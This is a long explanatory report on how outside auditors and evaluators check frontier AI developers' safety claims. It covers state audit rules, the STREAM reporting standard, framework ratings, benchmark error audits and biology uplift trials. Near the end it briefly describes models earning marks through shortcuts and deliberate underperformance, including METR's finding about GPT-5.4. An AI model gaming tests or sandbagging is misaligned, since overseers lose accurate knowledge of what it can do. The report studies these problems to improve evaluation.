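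The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redactions and false statements. So the auditor has to consider whether the developer disclosed outside evaluators' involvement and whether it followed its framework. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so a developer could pass with poor virology questions if it used them as its framework describes.

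The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it's less clear whether a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee does, although Enron's auditor had this kind of conflict. The act also doesn't expressly stop auditors from judging tests they helped write. But it requires them to disclose any conflicts of interest and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule this out.

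Auditors get access to everything reasonably necessary, including the full versions of documents that the developer redacted for the public, but the developer can restrict their note-taking and make them read material on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a criticism that the developer disputes.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, so a named person attests to it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

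State officials may not see much more than the public does. The act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy, and even on request they get access only "with redactions". But another provision exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first public report could easily come out after the developer has replaced the models it covers.

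An unfavourable audit could give the attorney general good evidence that a developer broke its framework, but it isn't a violation in itself, and the auditor can't block a release. A developer that skips the audit risks the same fines as one that makes a false statement. Based on the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a first fine might cost less than even a moderately thorough audit. Later fines can reach $3 million each, so a company that kept refusing would soon stop saving money.

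### Rules for auditors and a voluntary accord

California is preparing rules for AI auditors but is not requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 covers a more select group, "independent verification organizations", which the state will designate for their expertise in assessing AI risks.

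The final text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for the organisations that assess AI companies. They should be independent of the company they assess in both operations and management. They can accept payment at market rates, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Each must report every year on its methods and on changes in funding that affect its independence. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example after a serious conflict of interest.

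SB 813 doesn't require developers to use these organisations. An earlier version gave them a strong reason to do so, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but they also can't use a lenient auditor's certificate to gain that presumption.

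*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, though without a system for approving auditors. California's criteria are due on the day Illinois' audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

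The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to a September 2026 NDTV Profit report, which said President Trump described it as "morally binding". Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee.

A signatory of the accord that never hires an auditor breaks its promise but doesn't violate any law, unless it has copied the promise into its safety framework. The states can fine developers for not following their frameworks. The accord presumably can't replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules only if the federal one requires substantially equivalent audits, among other things.

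### A worked example

Suppose a large developer releases a model in 2028, when all of these rules apply. The developer paid five virologists to write 200 questions, ran the test itself, and published only the model's score of 61%. The virologists never saw the model or its answers.

| Duty | Has the developer met it? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish its approach to using third parties (three states) | Depends on its framework | The score has no bearing on this |
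| Summarise its risk assessments and their results (three states) | Only partly | A bare score is a result, but it doesn't explain the test |
| State the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement (three states) | Unclear | The virologists may not count as evaluators |
| Have independent external evaluators test the model (EU code) | No, unless an exception applies | The virologists wrote questions but tested nothing |
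| Hire an independent auditor every year (Illinois) | No | Nobody outside checked the developer's compliance |

SB 813 and the White House accord add no legal duty here.

The unclear case depends on what counts as an evaluator. On a narrow reading, an evaluator is someone who judges a model, which these virologists did not do. On a broader reading, the term covers anyone outside the company who substantially shaped the evaluation, since the report is meant to show the public how the developer reached its conclusions. The narrow reading seems more natural, but under it the developer would report that no third-party evaluator took part, and readers might assume that its own engineers had written the virology questions.

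The answer could change if the virologists had played a slightly different role. If they had also marked the model's answers, it would be hard to deny that they were evaluators, because they would have judged its performance. It would still be doubtful whether they were evaluators if they had only taken the test to provide a human baseline.

The developer could avoid the problem by writing, "Five outside virologists wrote the questions. No outsider ran or reviewed the test." That wording would be accurate on either reading and would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. If the developer instead wrote "independently evaluated by virologists," it would risk making a misleading statement. An Illinois auditor could ask to see the virologists' contracts and compare them with that claim.

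## How can a reader check a claim of outside input?

No outside auditor has to examine a developer's claims about its virologists until Illinois' audit duty begins in 2028. Until then, readers have to check such claims themselves from what the developer and the outsiders publish. They can look for six kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: a named outsider, a description of what the outsider did, the outsider's own publication, a list of recommendations with the developer's responses, a statement from someone who has seen the withheld details, and a repeat of the test by someone else. However, a vague statement from a government institute can be worth less than a good list of recommendations.

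### Who the outsider is and what it did

If a system card names the outside experts, readers can ask them about the claim. Naming them also makes exaggeration riskier for the developer, because the experts could object in public. But a contract may prevent them from objecting, so their silence doesn't show that they agree with the system card.

Naming an outside organization can also lead readers to credit it with work it didn't do. If a card mentions SecureBio next to a virology score, SecureBio may have run the test or may only have written the questions.

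Names usually matter less for individual experts. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out anything likely to identify a particular grader, but they still ask for the number of graders, their qualifications, their employers and how the developer found them. "Five microbiologists, all from one university department" is more useful to a reader than five unfamiliar names, because the shared department suggests that they may have the same blind spots.

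A reader can tell which parts of the result the outsider could have affected if the developer describes the outsider's role. If the developer and an outsider built a test together, McCaslin and colleagues also want the developer to state its own part. OpenAI's phrase "in collaboration with Gray Swan" doesn't specify what OpenAI did.

They also tried to avoid questions that a developer could answer without giving useful information. Almost any sentence could answer "Does it describe how the test was developed?", so they preferred narrower questions, such as whether the report gives the question writers' experience in the field and whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. Readers can use the same questions to check any system card.

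A developer can describe precisely and truthfully what outsiders did and still leave out what they thought. For example, it could report in its card that three virologists spent a week reviewing the questions, but not that they wanted to drop a third of them.

### What the outsider publishes

Readers can learn which account an outside expert endorses from what the expert itself publishes. For example, the word "validate" in OpenAI's card overstated METR's role, and readers needed METR's own report on gpt-oss to see that.

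Before relying on an outsider's publication, a reader should find out which version of the model it covers and whether the developer could change the text. METR now usually explains this, sometimes in a footnote. If an outsider doesn't mention any restrictions, it may have had none, or its contract may forbid it to discuss them.

Agreement between the two accounts is also weaker evidence if one copied a number from the other, because the reader then has only one source for it. METR, for example, may have copied its count of the gpt-oss recommendations that OpenAI followed.

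A list of recommendations with the developer's responses shows that the advice was specific enough to act on. The rejected recommendations are often the most informative, because the developer has to defend its decision and readers can judge its reasons. But the developer usually decides what counts as "implemented", and it may have limited what the outsiders could recommend, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A high acceptance rate may then mean only that the developer asked for small improvements.

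It's more convincing if the reader can see the change, as with TroubleshootingBench, though the developer may have planned such a change anyway.

### Statements about withheld details

If details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an outsider, who then signs or publishes a statement about them (an attestation).

McCaslin and colleagues include attestations in their standard. A developer loses no points for withholding sensitive information if its report confirms that it shared this specific information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and if that party provides a statement about it. They suggest this for methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and for cases where the developer can't prove how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities without revealing sensitive techniques.

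How much an attestation proves depends on its wording. If an institute writes, "We received a full description of the developer's methods," it confirms only that the developer sent some documents. "We examined the methods and would have used similar ones" is a judgement about their quality, although the reader still has to trust the institute's competence and independence. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a statement "relevant to this information", a request that even a weak statement could meet. In a good statement, the outsider would say what it saw and when, what it concluded, and what it asked for but didn't get.

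METR came close to such a check in 2025, when it read Anthropic's unredacted report on sabotage and judged the redactions fair. OpenAI's assurance to METR that their results didn't contradict each other is much weaker, because only OpenAI had seen its own results.

Outsiders can also confirm when something happened. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for gpt-oss, but METR couldn't check this. A dated note from a government institute saying it had received the thresholds before the tests began would have settled the question without making them public. McCaslin and colleagues give full credit only if a developer states whether it preregistered, publicly or with a credible third party, the results that would have changed its conclusion.

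### Repeating the test

If someone else runs the test and gets the same score, the result probably doesn't depend on a mistake in the developer's software or on the developer's honesty. No other check establishes this as directly. But a second run can't show that the test measures a dangerous ability. If the answer key is wrong, both groups will get the same wrong score. The two runs may share other weaknesses too. For example, SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning.

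A second group may get a different score even if the developer was right, because the two groups may have used different prompts, model versions or answer formats, as happened with SecureBio's virology test. The second group therefore needs a detailed account of the original test. McCaslin and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, or private software or questions.

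Full replication is therefore rare for the most dangerous abilities. Readers often have to rely on a similar test by another group, which is less useful for finding an error in a particular score.

### STREAM, a standard for reporting tests

McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") in August 2025. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks and is meant to make developers publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the tests.

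The group included staff from METR and SecureBio, and it consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. These people know how the tests work in practice, but some had an interest in the result, since SecureBio's benchmarks are among those developers report.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | Criteria | What the developer should report | Where outsiders come in |
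| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger being tested, what a high or low score would mean, and an example question | Whether the developer interprets scores differently from the test's designer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers | Who wrote the answer key, who graded, and how far the graders agreed |
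| Model elicitation | 3 | Version of the model, active safeguards, and efforts to bring out its full ability | Attestations about sensitive methods |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | No specific requirement |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Number of participants, their qualifications, recruitment, time and incentives |
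| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, time for review, and disagreements | Whether the developer registered its interpretation with a third party |

A report gets 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. Each criterion has a minimum that the developer must meet completely to get the half point. For a human baseline, the developer must give the number of participants and their qualifications to get the half point, and also explain how it recruited them to get the full point.

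Only information in the report itself counts. If the benchmark's original paper gives human scores but the developer leaves them out of its system card, the developer gets no credit for them, because few readers will search through several papers to interpret one score. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria, so a good average across them is not enough.

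STREAM grades how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for an honest, detailed account of a bad test, though readers would be able to see its flaws. The first version also doesn't fully cover uplift trials or expert probing, where outsiders often contribute most. For instance, it wouldn't be enough to judge Anthropic's account of the trial that Deloitte marked.

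### The first comparison

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applies the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three researchers who judged the reports had all helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the scores and voted on the few remaining disagreements. Only one researcher did the initial scoring for Gemini. The researchers sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

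For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for 8 of those 16, at least one report met it fully. No report even partly met the other 7, which include giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating which results would have changed the conclusion.

The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, so it overstates how well each one did. Anthropic met at most 11 criteria for any single test, even counting partial credit. OpenAI met 11 for its written version of ProtocolQA but only 8 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Google DeepMind never met more than 5.

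STREAM also has 28 criteria according to the paper, but the results count only 23, and the paper doesn't explain why. This is probably because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply when people grade the answers, and another three when a model does. Similarly, three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. If each pair of alternatives shares the same rows, the total is 28 − 3 − 2 = 23.

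The same reasoning explains some of the smaller totals, but not all. A graded test with no human baseline has 22 applicable criteria, which is the total for OpenAI's long-form questions. A multiple-choice test needs no graders, so without a human baseline it has 19, which is the total for Gemini's tests. However, OpenAI's written ProtocolQA had a human baseline, so it should have 23, but the paper gives 20.

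The comparison is limited evidence about current system cards, because all three reports date from spring 2025. The researchers warned that their results might not be representative and recommended repeating the exercise for later models. Developers have since filled some of the gaps. For example, in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set an indicative threshold for each of its four tests for High biological capability. The criterion on what would have changed the conclusion also requires a developer to explain how the results combine, such as whether a model that passes three of the four tests counts as High.

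### Scoring the promises

STREAM helps a reader assess a particular test. Two ratings are meant to answer broader questions, such as whether a company is generally open to outside input, but neither establishes whether an outsider contributed to a given test.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

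One criterion covers third-party validation of risk models, the accounts of how an AI model could lead to harm. To do well, a company must either have these accounts reviewed by independent experts who are "accountable for the opinions they give" or explain why it relies on internal expertise instead. This is a demanding standard for outside advice. An expert who answers an anonymous survey about thresholds, for example, isn't accountable in this way.

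No company scored above 50% on this measure. Anthropic's score is based on a commitment to independent validation that covers only the security of its models. Its framework made no similar promise for its main risk areas, such as biological weapons.

The table lists this criterion with others about outsiders. The last column shows how much each one counts toward a company's total score, calculated by multiplying the published weights.

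| Criterion | Highest score | Companies with 0% | Share of total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third parties validate risk models | 50% (Anthropic, G42, xAI) | 5 | 2% |
| Third parties vet the methods of capability tests | 25% (G42, Magic) | 6 | 0.75% |
| Third parties replicate capability tests | 50% (Anthropic) | 5 | 0.75% |
| External auditors are involved | 90% (G42) | 1 | 2.5% |
| Company promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | 12 | About 0.2% |

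These five criteria account for only about 6% of the total, so a company could score highly while promising outsiders almost nothing. The tiny weight for non-interference is especially odd, because an outsider's publication is much less useful if the developer can suppress parts of it. For readers interested in outside input, the individual scores on these criteria are much more useful than the ranking.

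Stelling and colleagues sent no questionnaire and scored companies only on their published frameworks, so no company could improve its score with a private assurance. But the developers wrote those frameworks themselves, and the study measures what companies promise rather than what they do. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company can also do more than it promises. Anthropic, like every other company, scored 0% for non-interference, but METR has since published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports.

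Anthropic scored 75% for external audits because it promised roughly annual third-party reviews, but it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic had asked experts for advice and still not assess whether the company was right to reject it.

Anthropic's scores are also out of date, because they cover version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, which carried out the study, helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether any are too generous.

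### The AI Safety Index and its questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The indicators cover safety frameworks and five other areas: risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

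eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that no company got an overall grade above C+. The Future of Life Institute gave three companies a C+ and four an F in risk assessment, the area closest to capability testing. The best grade for information sharing was a B+, so the reviewers judged at least one company considerably better at disclosing its practices than at assessing risks.

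The reviewers relied mostly on public material, such as model cards, company policies, research and news reports. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. Five of eight companies took part for the previous edition, in December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called that a win for transparency.

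A questionnaire can reveal facts that a company hasn't put in its system cards, such as how long outsiders had access to a model or whether the company could edit their reports. But if the company gives a false or overly generous answer, reviewers may have no way to find out. If it doesn't answer, they can't easily tell whether its practices are poor or just poorly disclosed.

The index therefore relies on developers' own accounts more than its panel of outside reviewers might suggest. Developers write the model cards and company policies as well as the questionnaire answers. News reports and independent research give the reviewers some protection against false claims, but eWeek points out that the grades are averages of expert opinions, not audit results.

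The reviewers considered only evidence available by 3 June 2026, so they couldn't take account of the July attack on Hugging Face, METR's new access at Anthropic or OpenAI's embedded assessments. A reader who wants to know how these companies treat outsiders now will need newer documents.

### Checking one claim about GPT-6 Astra

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model on its Virology Capabilities Test. Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse.

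OpenAI names the outside group, SecureBio, which is easy to find. SecureBio has published reports on its tests of other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it would probably notice if OpenAI claimed a test that never took place.

The role is also fairly clear. SecureBio ran this test itself, whereas it only supplied the 322 questions for OpenAI's own virology test.

Next, the reader should look for SecureBio's own account of this test and compare the score, model version and dates. Without such an account, the figure depends on OpenAI having reported it correctly. OpenAI later corrected Astra's score on another SecureBio test because of a difference in web access, so the reader should use the latest version of the card and ask whether Astra also had web search during the virology test.

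SecureBio tested a pre-release version, and readers can't see how it differed from the one OpenAI released. Someone with access to both could attest that their abilities were similar. This could be more useful than a list of recommendations, which wouldn't help much because the claim is about a score.

A reader can make a rough comparison without repeating the whole test, because OpenAI gives the result of its own virology test in two forms. Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.11% with refusals counted as correct. The difference is the share of questions it refused, about 7.3%, so it answered about 92.7%. Its score on those was 55.78 divided by 0.927, or about 60.2%.

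That score is 2.4 percentage points above SecureBio's 57.8%, which also excludes refusals. For a score of 60% on about 300 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points, so chance alone could easily explain the gap. If both organisations used the same answer format, their results agree well.

This isn't a full replication, because the questions, prompts and model versions may have differed. SecureBio also supplied the questions for both tests, so mistakes in its answer key could have affected both scores. The 57.8% figure is still credible, but only a statement from SecureBio could establish whether it agreed with OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High.

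## What evidence is there that outside guidance makes tests better?

Even if a reader can confirm that SecureBio wrote a set of virology questions, that doesn't show the questions are better than ones OpenAI's staff could have written alone. To find out directly, someone would have to build the same test twice, once with outside specialists and once without. A third group, who didn't know which version was which, could then count the mistakes in each and see which version's scores better predicted what people could do with the model. Methodology reviews could be studied in a similar way. Outsiders would review a randomly chosen half of a developer's draft tests, and researchers would compare the two halves.

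Nobody seems to have published a study of whether outside guidance makes tests better. OpenAI changed several tests after the gpt-oss review, but without scores from before and after each change, readers can't tell how much more accurate the tests became. Much of the indirect evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where it's easier to prove an official answer wrong than in virology.

### Mistakes that specialists missed

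The evidence closest to a before-and-after comparison comes from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems taken from real open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of a fault, and succeeds if its fix passes automatic tests that the model can't see. Some of the original problems were unfair, because the tests rejected good fixes or the description left out something the tests required. In 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Developers widely reported scores on the new set, SWE-bench Verified.

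OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked the set again. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every issue they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix could still fail.

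That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI had picked the problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. A sample of failures will contain an unusually large share of impossible problems, because models keep failing them. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the error rate for the set would be 82 out of 500, or about 16%. The real rate is probably higher, because a sample of failures misses problems whose tests are so lax that they accept a bad fix.

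At least one in six of the problems that passed review by three experts was therefore flawed. OpenAI still considers the set a big improvement on the original. That is likely, but OpenAI didn't audit the original in the same way, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The later engineers also had an advantage, because they could focus on problems that o3 repeatedly failed. Expert review in 2024 could not have stopped models from memorising solutions that were already public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen them in training.

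OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five experienced software engineers looked at each task and formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis.

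This is fairly close to a comparison with and without specialists, at least for finding mistakes. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, while the engineers found 249, about a quarter more. The largest difference was in lax tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the other review. However, nobody established who was right about the disputed tasks, so the engineers may just have been stricter. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

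Someone outside OpenAI had also audited the whole set, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that between 15% and 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with lax tests, which a model can pass too easily. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two reviews give about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the outsider's range. The outsider reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply, so in this case good outside advice apparently didn't improve the benchmark.

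OpenAI concluded from the audit that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting material that programmers wrote for one another. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that this wouldn't be enough. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems for that purpose, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

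In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and the corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The original set had 350, according to systems-analysis.ru. The error rate was 38% in the hardest tier and 43% in the rest.

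The consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed much the same. A safety framework depends on the scores themselves, not just on which model is best at mathematics, so errors that lower every model's score could keep a dangerous model below a threshold. The flaw in ProtocolQA that OpenAI corrected for gpt-oss raised scores instead, so a developer can't assume that errors will make its tests overstate risk.

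An expert baseline gives some protection against faulty questions, because experts lose marks on them just as the model does. It can also give a rough idea of how many faulty questions there are. For example, if the experts' consensus score of 80% on the Gryphon questions comes from their pooled answers, they collectively disagreed with the answer key on a fifth of the questions. They may have been wrong every time, but it would be worth having another specialist check those questions before using 80% as a threshold.

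Physicists have found similar faults. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), domain experts checked two physics benchmarks, repaired faulty problems where they could, and excluded those they couldn't repair. The researchers concluded that the original evaluations were broken and that the best models had nearly saturated leading benchmarks. Each reviewer had to outline an approach to the problem before reading the official solution, which makes reviewers less likely to accept a confident but wrong solution. Developers could easily copy this step. Only one reviewer checked each problem, which is a weakness.

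Nobody appears to have published an audit of virology questions on this scale. Mistakes in those questions could be just as common and much harder to find. A mathematician can recheck a proof and a programmer can run the code, but the right answer to a question about a failed experiment may depend on work that nobody has repeated. Developers could still use the method that worked for SWE-bench Verified, by sending specialists the questions that strong models keep getting wrong.

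### From test scores to the laboratory

Test questions may measure the wrong thing even when their answer key is perfect. A biology test is meant to show whether a model would help someone do dangerous work, and the best check on that so far is a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

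The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone, without protocols or technical help, on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

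The researchers chose models, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for their high scores on biology benchmarks such as ProtocolQA and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The models ran without the companies' safety filters. On the virology test, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Anyone who took that result as a measure of practical help would have expected the group with models to do much better.

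Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. On growing cells, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models got through the step. They then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after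 seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, which makes it hard to shape the result afterwards.

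A computer-based study of the same generation of models had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to answer questions and solve design problems from eight biology benchmarks. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Only 10 people, all without a science background, did the written tasks, and only 47, all with a science background, did the programming tasks.

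The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things. The computer-based study measured success by benchmark scores, and the models were already very good at benchmarks. Many scored higher alone than the novices using them did. The study shows that novices can extract much of a model's knowledge and use it to answer test questions. It can't show whether benchmark scores predict anything else, because it measured no other outcome. In the laboratory study, participants had to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and then do the physical work themselves. Both groups in that study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

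None of this shows that specialists wrote bad questions. The virology test may measure a model's knowledge quite accurately, and developers may be wrong to assume that this knowledge would help a beginner. The trial also included no test that a developer wrote without specialists, and such a test might have predicted the result even less well. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much GPT-6 Astra would help.

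The trial does count against specialists' judgement about which steps are hard. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run a pilot, but the work as a whole was still considerably harder for novices than the team expected, while growing cells was much easier. Growing cells was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without AI models managed it. Developers rely on the same kind of judgement when they choose the bottleneck for a test.

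### What specialists expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before they knew it. They were 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions but usually no special knowledge of the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

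| Group | Would succeed with the internet only | Would succeed with models as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know the most about this work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. The differences between the groups are uncertain, since there were only 17 virologists and none of the statistical comparisons was clearly significant. Still, the virologists expected nearly a third of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet and no model, over four times the actual share. Experienced people may forget how hard it is to begin, which is another reason for caution when expert panels judge how much a model would help a novice.

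In an earlier study, specialists made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's test scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. Testing that SecureBio helped with showed that o3 already had.

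Specialists expected the test to be harder for models than it was, and a later group expected models to be more useful in the laboratory than they were. Perhaps both groups overrated the test. The median expert in the earlier study put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. In the later survey, long after o3 had matched them, the median forecast for a similar outbreak was 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different people slightly different questions, but it suggests that a developer should be careful with an expert's answer to "what score would worry you?"

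Showing the experts some results seems to help them agree, though they may still be wrong. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the 77 forecasters again after telling them the outcome of the trial and what the others had predicted. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the range of opinion narrowed notably. OpenAI could have used a second round like this when it surveyed 14 experts about its provisional thresholds for Critical biological ability. It could also have included a few good forecasters, although even the superforecasters expected models to double the success rate.

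### How well outsiders run tests

Some outside firms and institutes also build and run the environments in which models are tested, and for this work good engineering matters as much as knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) sets out what the company wants from these organizations. It deals mainly with the harness, the set of tools, prompts and memory around a model that lets it carry out a long task.

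The right harness depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest setup a capable user could plausibly have. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, budget and scoring the same for both. To show that safeguards hold, the evaluator should attack them as hard as a realistic adversary would. An evaluator who uses a comparison test to estimate the most a model can do will probably get too low an estimate.

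When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. An outside tester who stopped at 10 million might have mistaken the effect of a small budget for a limit of the model.

The playbook also lists five things that can make a score misleading: shortcuts that earn marks without doing the task, refusals, exposure to the answers, broken problems, and deliberate underperformance. One of its examples is close to a direct test of human checking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. People then read the model's apparent successes and found that some came from shortcuts. Without those, the estimate for the same model on the same tasks fell to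 about 6 hours.

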